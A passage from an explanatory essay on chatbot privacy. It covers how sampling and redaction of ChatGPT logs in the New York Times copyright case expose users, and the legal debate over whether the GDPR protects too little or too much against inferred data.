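The first objection is strong, because one intimate conversation can be enough to identify its writer. The second is weaker if OpenAI picked the conversations at random. There were at least 20 billion to choose from, so each had at most a one-in-1,000 chance of selection. The chance that the sample contains even two of the hospital worker's four chats is therefore about six in a million. Sampling protects well against someone combining details from several chats, probably better than the masking does. It does much less for people who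 revealed everything in one conversation. If one conversation in 1,000 identified its writer (an invented rate), the sample would still expose 20,000 people to the lawyers who read it.

On 15 January, Wang called the volume of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. Redacting less presumably leaves more quasi-identifiers in the text, so users' privacy depends more on the protective order.

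Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing tools that could search them. They also alleged that OpenAI already had about 78 million de-identified conversations before the lawsuit, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. If so, it is harder to accept that preparing a sample was an exceptional burden. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the accusations and said it was protecting its users. By November 2026 the copyright claims were awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide them without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

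### Too few rights, or a law without limits

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that people have little practical control over what companies infer about them, even where an inference counts as personal data. People have to discover that the inference exists, and a company may cite trade secrets to withhold details. A prediction such as "likely to miss a loan payment" is difficult to correct because it can't be checked like an address. The Court of Justice had suggested in earlier cases that data protection law isn't meant to judge whether an assessment of someone is sound. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance and let people challenge them afterwards.

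Zaman and Garimella go further in writing that laws such as the GDPR offer "virtually no protection" against inferred data. That now seems too strong. Besides the Lithuanian ruling on deduced facts, the Court held in 2023 that if a lender relies heavily on a credit score, producing the score can itself be an automated decision, which brings extra rights. However, a guess that decides which adverts someone sees may not affect them enough to qualify.

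The opposing worry is that the law already covers too much. In 2018 the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned that as analysis improves, almost any information could come to relate to an identifiable person, and the GDPR would become a "law of everything" whose duties nobody could meet. Truth on the Market argues that regulators already interpret the law this broadly and would read any new exemptions narrowly. If every chat message that slightly raised the estimated odds that a user has an illness were health data, a provider might need explicit consent to answer an ordinary question about rice.

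The EDPB's conditions for a meaningful inference set some limit, but they are part of a test for anonymity, and a provider that knows who its users are can't use them to avoid the GDPR. Both complaints can be true, since a law can cover nearly every message a chatbot receives and still give a user little help with a wrong guess. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would avoid some of the overreach because it focuses on high-risk inferences and how companies use them. It would not cover the question about rice unless someone used the answer to set the price of the user's insurance.
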